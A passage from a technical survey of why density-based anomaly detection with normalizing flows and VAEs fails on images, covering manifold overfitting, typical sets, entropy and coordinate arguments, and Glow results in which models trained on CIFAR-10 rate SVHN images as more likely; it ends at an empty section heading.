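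In a 2020 experiment, Brehmer and Cranmer drew 10,000 points near a circle, most of them in its upper half, and fitted a model that learns both a curve and a density along it. The curve followed the circle closely in the upper half but departed from it in the lower half, where the training points were sparse. Brehmer and Cranmer had deliberately kept the networks simple, so a larger model might extrapolate better, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

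### Manifold overfitting

Nonlinear models have a further problem when they learn the noise level. If the data lay exactly on the line in the example, each tenfold cut in the noise would add about 2.3 to the log-density of every data point, so the log-density could grow without limit. In image data with thousands of thin directions, the same increase would be available in each one.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show the consequence with data that take only two values, −1 in 30% of cases and 1 in 70%. The model is a mixture of two bell curves of equal width, and training can adjust their positions, shared width and weights. With the curves centred on −1 and 1, the average log-likelihoods are as follows.

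| Weight on −1 | Weight on 1 | Width (standard deviation) | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.7 (correct) | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 4.80 |

Suppose the data take only two values and the model places a narrow peak at each. Halving the width of the peaks can raise the likelihood by more than badly wrong weights on them lower it. The likelihood can therefore grow without bound while the model learns the wrong distribution over the two values. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting, because the density concentrates around the surface on which the data lie but can converge to an arbitrary distribution along it.

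Their theorem extends the example to any smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the data. For any smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it matches the data, some sequence of full-dimensional densities approaches that distribution while growing without bound at every point on the surface and falling to zero off it. The proof constructs the sequence by adding normal noise to the chosen distribution and shrinking the noise toward zero.

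Maximizing the likelihood minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the model only if the data have a density. Data confined to a lower-dimensional surface have none, and their KL divergence from every full-dimensional model is infinite, so raising the likelihood doesn't reduce it. Unlike ordinary overfitting, manifold overfitting doesn't show up on a test set, because new data lie on the same surface and get the same enormous densities. It can also persist with unlimited data, whereas ordinary overfitting fades as the data grow.

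The theorem shows that a model can have a high likelihood and the wrong distribution, but not that training must produce such a model. In the table, the correct weights give a higher likelihood than the wrong ones at any given width. The experiments are more worrying. When Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues fitted a VAE to the two-point data, it gave the value 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.70, even after they rounded its outputs to −1 or 1. They also trained an energy-based model, which learns a density up to an unknown constant factor, on points around a circle. It found the circle but placed the highest density at the top, although the data were densest on the right.

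Flows are exposed to this problem because an invertible map between spaces of equal dimension always gives a density over the whole space. VAEs with a Gaussian decoder are exposed because of the decoder's noise. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, had already proved a version of the theorem for these VAEs, assuming that training can adjust the noise and that the latent space has at least as many dimensions as the surface. The ELBO can then grow without bound, and its gap to the log-likelihood can close, even as the model learns the wrong distribution. They also proved that under these conditions the VAE learns to reconstruct every point on the surface perfectly, so a VAE can compress data very well and still estimate its density poorly. Latent variables that the surface does not need revert to the prior, which matters for experiments that enlarge the latent space.

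How far this applies to digital images depends on how a model treats pixels. A decoder that assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible pixel values cannot increase its likelihood without limit, because no probability exceeds 1. The survey attributes part of the best VAEs' success on images to this limit. Flow researchers add uniform noise to whole-number pixel values, which also limits the average log-likelihood. But data with a little noise still vary very little in most directions, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues expect similar problems whenever the data lie close to a surface, even if not exactly on it.

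Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) tested an obvious remedy in *Denoising Deep Generative Models* by adding normal noise to the training images. In some versions, they also removed the noise from generated samples. Adding noise alone improved the FID of flows from 137 to 103 on MNIST and from 111 to 72 on Fashion-MNIST, but made no clear difference on SVHN or CIFAR-10. VAEs hardly benefited, and the denoising steps helped only in some cases. The researchers suspect that the noisy data were still too sharply concentrated for the models to learn properly.

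Despite this failure, an input like A should still stand out to an anomaly detector, because the density collapses off the surface. The detector's ranking of inputs along the surface is less trustworthy. With the wrong weights in the table, it would assign −1 four times the density of 1, although 1 occurs more than twice as often.

### Flows that lose their inverse

A flow's density also depends on the function being invertible, which rounding can undermine. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a coupling layer, like the one worked through above, that multiplies x₂ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After ten such layers, inputs with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2 give outputs that differ by only 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision numbers of this size are about 10⁻⁸ apart, so the two inputs can no longer be distinguished.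 The map is still invertible in exact arithmetic, but running it backwards amplifies the rounding error ten times per layer.

The volume term discourages such shrinkage near the training data but not elsewhere. Behrmann and colleagues took a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, ran up to 10,000 images from each of several other sources through it and back, and counted how often the result was infinite.

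| Test images | Glow: share with infinite error | Residual Flow: share with infinite error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| SVHN | 0% | 0% |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 24.9% | 0% |
| Texture | 37.0% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0% |
| Random noise, three kinds | 100% | 0% |

Residual Flow limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink its input. Its errors stayed below 0.08 on every set.

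Behrmann and colleagues argue that where the inverse fails, the change-of-variables formula no longer applies and the likelihood is meaningless. But a detector computes the density in the forward direction only, and they tested reconstruction rather than detection, so their results do not show how much these failures worsen the ranking of inputs. Glow inverted every SVHN image, so a failing inverse cannot explain why flows trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN high densities.

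Limiting the coupling layer's scale factor to between 0.5 and 1, instead of between 0 and 1, eliminated the unstable samples of a CIFAR-10 flow without worsening its bits per dimension (3.50 against 3.51). In a two-dimensional test, though, this version still became numerically non-invertible far from the data. Behrmann and colleagues proved that coupling layers that scale their input have no overall limit on how much they can magnify errors, whereas layers that only shift it do.

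The 2024 survey proves that some instability is unavoidable. As any full-dimensional model approaches the distribution of data on a thin surface, its density must grow without bound on or near the surface and shrink to zero away from it, however the model was trained. A penalty that prevents this therefore also prevents the model from learning the data exactly. The instability that Chen, Gu and colleagues found at very low noise levels fits this result.

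### Compressing first, then fitting a density

If the mismatch in dimensions is to blame, one remedy is to remove it before fitting a density. An autoencoder, a VAE or a similar model compresses each input to a short code, and a separate density model then learns the distribution of the codes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that this two-step procedure can recover the true distribution if the code has as many dimensions as the surface the data lie on and the decoder reconstructs every data point perfectly. The codes then fill their space instead of lying on a lower-dimensional surface within it, so maximum likelihood works as it should.

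Dai and Wipf built such a model in 2019 from two VAEs, training the second on the codes of the first. The second can be quite small because it works in few dimensions. Training both together generally does not improve the results, because the reconstruction term then dominates and the extra parameters tend to tighten the fit to the surface slightly instead of correcting the distribution of the codes.

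In 2022, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues ran experiments that support this explanation. For all image datasets, they fixed the code at 20 dimensions, close to earlier estimates of the intrinsic dimension, and compared FID scores.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 197 | 189 | 312 | 270 |
| Larger VAE | 184 | 179 | 300 | 258 |
| Larger VAE, noise added to the data | 186 | 183 | 302 | 258 |
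| VAE with a flow as its prior, trained together | 163 | 159 | 253 | 262 |
| VAE, then a flow trained on its codes | 70 | 73 | 53 | 175 |

The last two rows describe networks of identical design, so the gain comes from training them in sequence. All these scores are poor by current standards, and they measure the quality of generated images rather than densities. Sequential training is still in use, both in latent diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, and in STARFlow.

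The theorem's conditions never hold exactly, because reconstruction is never perfect and nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of real images. If the code is too long, some of the mismatch remains, and if it is too short, it cannot represent the surface. Some surfaces do not fit even a code of the right length. For example, an encoder that maps a circle onto a line has to cut it somewhere, so points that are close together in the data but on either side of the cut get codes that are far apart.

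The two-step approach can also provide a density for models that lack one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a Wasserstein autoencoder, which learns an encoder and a decoder without computing a likelihood. They then fitted various density models to its codes and used the density of each image's code to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The table gives the accuracy of the best threshold when images above it must be classed as familiar and both groups have equal weight. When the accuracy is below 50%, the unfamiliar images tend to get the higher densities.

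| Model | Trained on Fashion-MNIST, tested against MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Flow on pixels | 36.4% | 18.6% |
| Wasserstein autoencoder, then flow | 95.4% | 46.1% |
| VAE on pixels | 96.1% | 23.8% |
| Wasserstein autoencoder, then VAE | 92.5% | 41.4% |
| Energy-based model on pixels | 32.5% | 46.4% |
| Wasserstein autoencoder, then energy-based model | 57.2% | 49.3% |

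Compression turned the flow's reversed ranking on Fashion-MNIST into a good one. On CIFAR-10 the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the score went from ranking the two groups in the wrong order to hardly separating them. Removing the thin directions took away most of the misleading signal but did not add a correct one. The plain VAE reached 96.1% on Fashion-MNIST, although VAEs with a different type of decoder had failed on the same pair in earlier work. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues do not explain the difference.

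A detector that scores only the code, such as the latent mean in the linear example, misses inputs such as A. It also needs some measure of what the compression lost.

### Flows from a lower-dimensional latent space

Brehmer and Cranmer's manifold-learning flow, or M-flow, computes both quantities within one model. It pads a latent vector u with zeros to the length of the data and passes it through an ordinary invertible flow, whose outputs form a surface with as many dimensions as u. To score an input, the model runs the flow backwards, sets the padded coordinates to zero and runs the flow forwards again, which projects the input onto the surface. It then returns the distance between the input and its projection, and the density on the surface at the projection.

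That density needs a modified change-of-variables formula, because the Jacobian J of a map from few dimensions to many is not square:

log p(x′) = log p(u) − ½ log det(JᵀJ),

where x′ is the projection. In the linear example, the map is u → (3u, 0) and JᵀJ is 9. Point A projects to (0, 0), with a log-density of −2.02 on the line and a distance of 2. Point B has u = 5, a log-density of −14.52 and a distance of 0. The two numbers do not combine automatically, since one is a density per unit of length along the line and the other is a distance. A VAE's decoder noise provides that conversion, whereas the user of an M-flow has to choose one.

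Maximum likelihood alone cannot train such a model. Brehmer and Cranmer show why with an example. The data vary along the vertical axis with standard deviation 1, and the model is a line through the origin at an adjustable angle, with a bell curve along it. The correct vertical line has an average log-likelihood of −1.42. If the line is horizontal instead, every data point projects onto the origin, and a bell curve with standard deviation 0.01 gives 3.69. Narrowing the curve raises this without limit. Adding the reconstruction error to the objective does not fix the problem, because the horizontal line's error is finite and cannot offset an unlimited gain in likelihood.

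The solution is to train an M-flow in two phases. The first adjusts the surface to minimize reconstruction error, and the second adjusts the density along it to maximize likelihood. This also saves computation. The log-determinant of JᵀJ does not reduce to a simple sum over layers, but the density phase can leave it out because it does not depend on the parameters being adjusted.

One experiment compared the models on data from a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The unfamiliar inputs came from the same distribution, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 added in all three directions, which mostly pushes points off the surface. An ordinary flow reached an AUROC of 0.990 using its density as the score. The best M-flow, trained by alternating between its two training phases, reached 0.986, and an autoencoder with a flow on its codes reached 0.990. The M-flows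 did better at inferring the parameter that had generated the data, where accuracy along the surface matters more. The ordinary flow therefore detected off-surface anomalies as well as the other models, at least in three dimensions.

Later researchers have tried to train the surface and the density together. According to the survey, the usual approach adds a penalty for reconstruction error to the modified likelihood and approximates the determinant to save computation, but it is hard to scale beyond images the size of CIFAR-10's. The survey also reports a 2024 argument by Sorrenson and colleagues that even this objective can grow without limit if the networks are flexible enough, because the model can learn a surface that curves ever more sharply instead of the one the data lie on.

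## Why a high density need not mean a familiar input

A flow or VAE trained on pictures of clothing may assign handwritten digits a higher density than clothes, although it never generates a digit. Bishop's rule, which flags low-density inputs as anomalies, then fails, and theorists disagree about whether the rule or the models are at fault. The rule is at fault if even a perfect model of the clothing images would give digits a high density, because better training could not help. Otherwise, the cause is estimation error, the difference between the model's density and the true one.

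Several arguments suggest that even a perfect density estimate can mislead about whether an input is familiar. They concern typical sets, entropy, the difference between density and probability mass, and the choice of coordinates.

### Typical sets

In many dimensions, samples from a distribution may never fall near its densest point. For example, a standard normal distribution with 3,072 variables, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, is densest at the centre, where every variable is 0. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78. Nearly all samples therefore lie within two units of 55.4, the square root of 3,072, from the centre.

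The log-density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre. The log-density at the centre therefore exceeds the samples' average by 1,536 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), or 0.72 bits per dimension. The samples' log-densities have a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

Samples rarely fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. At a distance of 55.4 from the centre, the density is about 10¹²⁴ times lower than at 50, but a thin shell there has about 10¹³⁷ times the volume of an equally thin shell at 50, so it holds roughly 10¹³ times as much probability.

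The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed it as the reason that density misleads. They adapt a definition from information theory. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. For a single input, x belongs to the typical set if

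|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for a small margin ε. For the standard normal this becomes ½ |D − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the centre. If the centre is a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density of all, yet no sample resembles it. Nalisnick and colleagues saw a parallel in a model trained on Fashion-MNIST. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tried, but the model never generated one. They concluded that a detector should flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

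The argument assumes that log-densities concentrate around their average, as they do for the normal distribution. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) are sympathetic to the argument but know of proofs of this concentration only for two classes of distribution, neither of which covers natural images in general. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimated image densities in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* and found that an image's probability varies significantly with its content. This gives a reason to doubt the assumption, because if the log-densities of ordinary images are widely scattered, no narrow band around the average can hold nearly all of them.

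Wang and colleagues also showed that the reversed ranking does not require a neural network. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to CIFAR-10, and its density gave an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. This result fits the typical-set account, but a normal distribution is such a crude model of photographs that estimation error could explain it equally well.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent digits, each 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences have about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is atypical, although it is about 850 billion times more probable than any particular sequence with 75 ones. Sequences with exactly 75 ones are more probable as a group only because there are about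 2.4 × 10²³ of them. Replacing one of them in the typical set with the sequence of 100 ones keeps the set the same size and slightly increases its total probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore do not justify calling the sequence of 100 ones anomalous.

Unfamiliar images can also fall inside the typical set. In *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020) trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, rescaled the latent vectors of unfamiliar images to the length of a typical sample, and decoded them. The decoded images resembled the originals. They also doubled the contrast of SVHN images, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 then gave these images about the same range of densities as CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector that flags unusually high or low densities cannot catch such images.

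### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation based on a short piece of algebra. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of unfamiliar inputs and M that of the model, with density m. Write E_P for the average over inputs from P. The earlier formula for the KL divergence then rearranges to

E_P[log m(x)] = −H(P) − KL(P ‖ M),

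and the same holds with Q in place of P. Subtracting one average from the other yields

E_P[log m(x)] − E_Q[log m(x)] = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P).

Bishop's rule works on average only if the left side is positive. The first KL divergence helps, because it grows as the unfamiliar inputs depart from the model. The entropies can help or hurt. Entropy is high for a source whose inputs spread over a large volume, such as varied photographs, and low for a source of plain, similar images. With a perfect model, M equals P and KL(P ‖ M) is zero, so the unfamiliar inputs get the higher average log-density whenever

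KL(Q ‖ P) < H(P) − H(Q).

For example, suppose a model has exactly learned the density of P, the 3,072-dimensional standard normal. Let Q be the same distribution with half the standard deviation, like a set of images with half the contrast.

| Quantity | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| KL(Q ‖ M) | 977 |
| KL(P ‖ M) | 0 |
| H(Q) − H(P) | −2,129 |
| Average log-density of familiar minus unfamiliar inputs | −1,152 |

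The unfamiliar inputs have a higher log-density by 0.54 bits per dimension on average. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend the argument to individual inputs. If μ is the average log-density advantage of the unfamiliar inputs and σ² is the sum of the two groups' log-density variances, a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here that is 1 − 1,632/1,152², or 99.9%, so the AUROC is close to 0. Yet the two groups are easy to tell apart, since the unfamiliar inputs lie about 27.7 from the centre and the familiar ones about 55.4.

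If the roles are exchanged, a perfect model of the low-contrast source gives high-contrast inputs a log-density 4,608 nats lower than it gives low-contrast inputs, so Bishop's rule works. Trained models show the same pattern, going wrong when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones but not when the unfamiliar images are more complex.

In a recent test of this idea, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, raised the entropy of the unfamiliar source. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA and added normal noise to SVHN images only. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and came close to 1 once its standard deviation passed about 0.01. They also proved that the left side of the identity is then at least

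(D/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ M),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. The bound rises with σ. It ignores KL(Q ‖ M), however, and the noise can change that term too, by pushing images off the thin surface around which the model concentrates its density. The experiment therefore shows that noise restores the ranking, but not how much of the effect comes from entropy.

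The identity is exact when its terms are finite. If no input is possible under both P and Q and the model is perfect, KL(Q ‖ M) is infinite and the unfamiliar images get a density of zero, whatever their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that trained models do not behave this way, which suggests that poor fit is part of the problem. They did not measure the terms on real images because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

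### Density and probability mass

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) assume that familiar and unfamiliar images do not overlap. They find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They want to explain how a model can assign a high density to images it never generates.

Their answer is that a very dense region can hold almost no probability mass if its volume is small enough. They illustrate this with a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions, centred far apart. The familiar component has standard deviations σ, σ and ε along the three axes, so it is shaped like a thin disc. The unfamiliar component has standard deviations ε, σ and ε, so it is shaped like a needle, and it has a small weight δ in the mixture. In the table, σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001.

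| | Familiar component (disc) | Unfamiliar component (needle) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability mass | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Density at the centre | 634 | 6,349 |
| Volume (mass divided by density) | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mass within 0.01 of the centre | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The needle is ten times denser than the disc at its centre, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. It is the denser of the two whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. The disc has an intrinsic dimension of two because it varies in two directions, and the needle has an intrinsic dimension of one. Each extra thin direction in one component multiplies its density relative to the other by σ/ε, which is 10,000 here. If the unfamiliar source varied in ten fewer directions than the familiar one, it would be ten times denser even with a 10⁻³⁹ share of the mass, which is too small for anyone ever to see a sample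 from it.

This also explains why the failure happens in only one direction. If the needle were the familiar component and the disc the unfamiliar one, the disc would need more than 99.99% of the mass to be denser at its centre than the needle, and the model would generate almost nothing but samples from the disc. Kamkari and colleagues use this reasoning to build a detector that combines the density with an estimate of the local intrinsic dimension.

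Mass cannot fully replace density, because the mass near an input depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Within 0.01 of the centre, the disc holds about six times as much mass as the needle, but within any distance shorter than about 0.0016, the needle holds more. Dimension describes how fast the mass grows with the radius. Between ε and σ, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the mass near the disc's centre but only doubles it near the needle's.

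The mixture shows that such a model is possible, but it doesn't explain why training would put even a little probability mass on images of house numbers. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier findings that image flows respond strongly to local pixel patterns, which many kinds of image share. They suspect that other generative models behave similarly.

### Coordinates

Measuring the bolts in metres instead of millimetres multiplied every density by the same factor, so the ranking did not change, but a nonlinear change of scale can reorder the inputs.

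Suppose a gauge reports each bolt's length as the fraction of normal bolts that are shorter. A 50 mm bolt reads 0.5, and a 50.5 mm bolt reads 0.9999997. The readings of normal bolts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every reading has a density of 1 and Bishop's rule cannot distinguish between the two bolts. Stretching the middle half of the scale tenfold lowers the density to 0.1 for bolts between 49.93 and 50.07 mm, the most ordinary half of production, while the 50.5 mm bolt still has a density of 1. Each reading still corresponds to exactly one length, so the gauge loses no information, but Bishop's rule now ranks the most ordinary bolts as the most suspicious.

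Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make the density of every point equal to any chosen score. The proof assumes that the original density is positive throughout a convex region and that the score is continuous with a positive lower bound. It stretches or squeezes only one coordinate, in proportion to the ratio of the original density to the chosen score. They conclude that a density cannot define an anomaly unless someone also justifies the coordinates.

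Holding the shape of the distribution fixed does not solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, one can exchange the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. They transform the distribution into a uniform one, rotate a small ball containing both points so that the points swap places, and then reverse the first transformation. The typical-set test also fails here because it uses only the density. So a flow whose latent variables follow a perfect standard normal distribution might still place a given anomaly anywhere in that distribution.

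Cameras, image processing and resizing all change the coordinates in ways that have nothing to do with anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image in which almost all pixels are nearly black, about one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer notices the white pixels, but the density rule flags only the dark grey ones, which have a density of 0.0001. The black and white pixels both have a density of about 0.001, because the black ones spread over a range of shades with 1,000 times the volume of the white ones.

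The change of coordinates also affects the entropy argument. KL divergences stay the same under an invertible, smooth change of coordinates, a known theorem that Zhang, Pan and colleagues use, but entropies can change. In coordinates that make P uniform on a unit cube, a perfect model gives every input a log-density of 0, and the entropy difference exactly cancels KL(Q ‖ P). The same two image sources can therefore have a reversed ranking in one set of coordinates and no difference in log-density in another.

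Zhang and colleagues object that an input the true distribution can never produce has zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can raise its density above that of a familiar input. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either image source makes every density positive. Trained models also spread some probability over the whole input space.

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor. Subtracting the log-density of a reference model also cancels H(Q) in the entropy identity. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is therefore a principled method and not a patch for a faulty one. It requires a background density, which is in effect a guess about how anomalies are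 distributed. Bishop's rule corresponds to Järve and colleagues' assumption that anomalies are spread evenly. But faulty bolts spread evenly in millimetres would not be spread evenly on the gauge's scale, where nearly all of them would read close to 0 or 1.

A detector has to assume something about where unfamiliar inputs come from, because Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector can beat chance against every possible unfamiliar source. For example, if the familiar data follow a two-dimensional standard normal, an unfamiliar source can be made by reflecting the samples in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants across the horizontal axis. All samples then lie in the other two quadrants, and half of the plane is empty. Reflection doesn't change a sample's distance from the centre, so its density under the normal stays the same, and any score computed from that density alone has an AUROC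 of 0.5.

### The dispute over estimation error

Zhang and colleagues blame the models. They think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10's true source would never produce a house number, even in an infinite sample. The correct density for SVHN images would then be zero, and any model that gives them a high density would be wrong. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

Their main objection to the typical-set account is that it requires the two sources to overlap, so no detector can separate them perfectly. This is true, but the unavoidable error may be tiny. The two normal distributions in the entropy example overlap everywhere, yet a detector that measures distance from the centre would almost never confuse them.

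They also show that, if the sources overlap, a worse model can make a better detector. They treated a published Glow as the true source, so that its density was known exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. With CelebA as the unfamiliar source, the AUROC was 0.96 for the true density and 0.98 for the second model's, although the second model fit the data worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45). Supporters of the typical-set account can accept this result, because the best score for telling two known distributions apart is the ratio of their densities, and an inaccurate density may resemble that ratio more closely than the true one does.

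A model can generate excellent samples, have a nearly perfect test likelihood and still fail as an anomaly detector. Suppose there are 1,000,000 equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A perfect model has an average negative log-likelihood of 13.8155 nats. Another model moves 1% of the probability to the unfamiliar images, spread evenly. Each of them now has a higher probability than any familiar image, but the average on familiar images rises only to 13.8255. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the average rises to 13.8156. The same construction works for continuous densities, with volumes in place of counts.

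Zhang and colleagues trained an image model called PixelCNN++ with an extra penalty that lowered the density of certain unfamiliar images, while the density of familiar images stayed high. So a model can rank the two groups correctly, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not seem to find such models. The penalty requires examples of the unfamiliar images, which are not usually available in advance.

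Kamkari and colleagues reply that poor fit cannot be the whole explanation, because the models they trained also assign lower densities to their own samples than to unfamiliar images. A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave clearly lower densities to the clothing it generated than to MNIST digits. This comparison involves no estimation error, because the flow computes the density of the same distribution it samples from. Real models can therefore assign high densities to images they have a negligible chance of generating.

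It does not show that the models fit well. Generated images almost always had lower densities than the real training images too, and with a perfect model the two groups would score alike. Replacing Q by M in the entropy identity gives

E_P[log m(x)] − E_M[log m(x)] = H(M) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ M).

If real images score higher than generated ones, the model must have higher entropy than the data, meaning it is more spread out. Zhang and colleagues expect this kind of error when a model is trained by maximum likelihood on limited data. Kamkari and colleagues accept that a model may differ from the true distribution in a region of tiny volume. The two groups agree on much of the mechanism and differ mainly on whether such an error counts as poor fit.

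We don't know whether a perfect model would also give house numbers higher densities than photographs, because nobody can compute the true density of either source. The success of detectors that flag unusually high densities doesn't settle the question because, as Zhang and colleagues note, such detectors would also work if the high densities were mistakes. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), about a detector that works in a flow's latent space, still lists typical sets and estimation error as rival explanations.

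### With and without a bottleneck

All four arguments apply to a flow's density. They also apply to a VAE's full density, because the decoder's noise spreads it over the whole input space. A bottleneck changes how strongly some of the arguments apply.

The typical-set effect weakens when a detector scores only a short code. For a standard normal with d variables, the log-density at the centre is √(d/2) standard deviations above that of the average sample. This gap is 39 standard deviations for 3,072 variables but only 3.2 for a code of 20, so many fewer anomalies can escape detection by lying near the centre.

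The entropy identity needs an extra term if the score is the ELBO. Let G(P) and G(Q) be the average gaps between log-density and ELBO for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Then

E_P[ELBO] − E_Q[ELBO] = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P) + G(Q) − G(P).

If the encoder approximates the posterior worse for unfamiliar inputs, G(Q) is larger than G(P), which works against the entropy effect. The identity does not apply directly to models such as the M-flow, whose density exists only on a lower-dimensional surface. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that differences in entropy affect these models less.

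A bottleneck also limits how much denser an unfamiliar input can be than familiar ones. If a VAE's decoder adds normal noise of standard deviation ε to every input value, the VAE's density is an average of normal densities, none of which exceeds (2πε²)^(−D/2). If familiar inputs vary with standard deviation σ along d latent directions, where d is the number of latent variables, their peak density is about (ε/σ)^d times that ceiling. An unfamiliar input can therefore be at most about (σ/ε)^d times as dense as the familiar peak. In a flow, the exponent can be as large as the number of input values, and ε can shrink separately in each direction. For 20 latent variables and the ratio of 10,000 used above, the VAE's limit is still 10⁸⁰, too high to offer practical protection. Kamkari and colleagues think their method could extend to VAEs by measuring the decoder's intrinsic dimension, but they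 tested it only on flows and diffusion models.

Compressing inputs to a short code does not prevent a change of coordinates from reordering densities. Le Lan and Dinh note that this holds even when the code contains only the relevant information. The theorem does not cover reconstruction error, which is not a density, but reconstruction error also depends on coordinates. Brightening the dark shades of every image and squeezing the light ones closer together would enlarge errors in shadows and shrink errors in highlights, which could reverse how two inputs rank by error.

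## Trained image models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained flows on one image dataset and found that the models assigned higher densities to images from another dataset. The researchers had expected lower densities for the unfamiliar images. Choi and Jang independently reported the same failure that year.

### Glow on familiar and unfamiliar images

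The flow was a version of Glow small enough to fit on one graphics processor, with 24 coupling layers for colour images and 32 for greyscale ones. The table gives its average bits per dimension.

| Test images | Trained on Fashion-MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The training images themselves | 2.90 | 3.39 |
| New images from the same dataset | 2.96 | 3.46 |
| Unfamiliar dataset (MNIST or SVHN) | 1.83 | 2.39 |
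| One constant value (black or mid-grey) | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Random pixel values | 8.69 | 15.77 |

Images of house numbers had a log density 1.08 bits per dimension higher than new CIFAR-10 photographs, or about 3,300 bits per image. Images of digits were 1.13 bits per dimension higher than images of clothing, or about 880 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole unfamiliar dataset was shifted towards higher densities, so the difference was not due to a few odd images. However, the model gave very low densities to random pixels, which are also unfamiliar.

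Another Glow model, trained on SVHN, reached 2.06 bits per dimension on new SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST reached 1.26 on new MNIST images. The model trained on animals and vehicles reached 2.39 on SVHN's house numbers, only 0.33 bits per dimension worse than the model trained on them. That gap is about 1,000 bits per image, so training on the right dataset does affect the density, but the difference between kinds of image is much larger.

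The effect occurs in only one direction. Glow models trained on SVHN and MNIST gave lower densities to CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST respectively, as Bishop's rule requires. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured both directions with Glow and with RealNVP, an older coupling flow. Their AUROC scores treat low density as the sign of an anomaly.

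| Trained on | Tested against | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 |

The two flows give very similar results on every pair. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, which both contain detailed photographs, the results are mediocre in both directions instead of succeeding clearly in only one.

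### Base density, volume and chance

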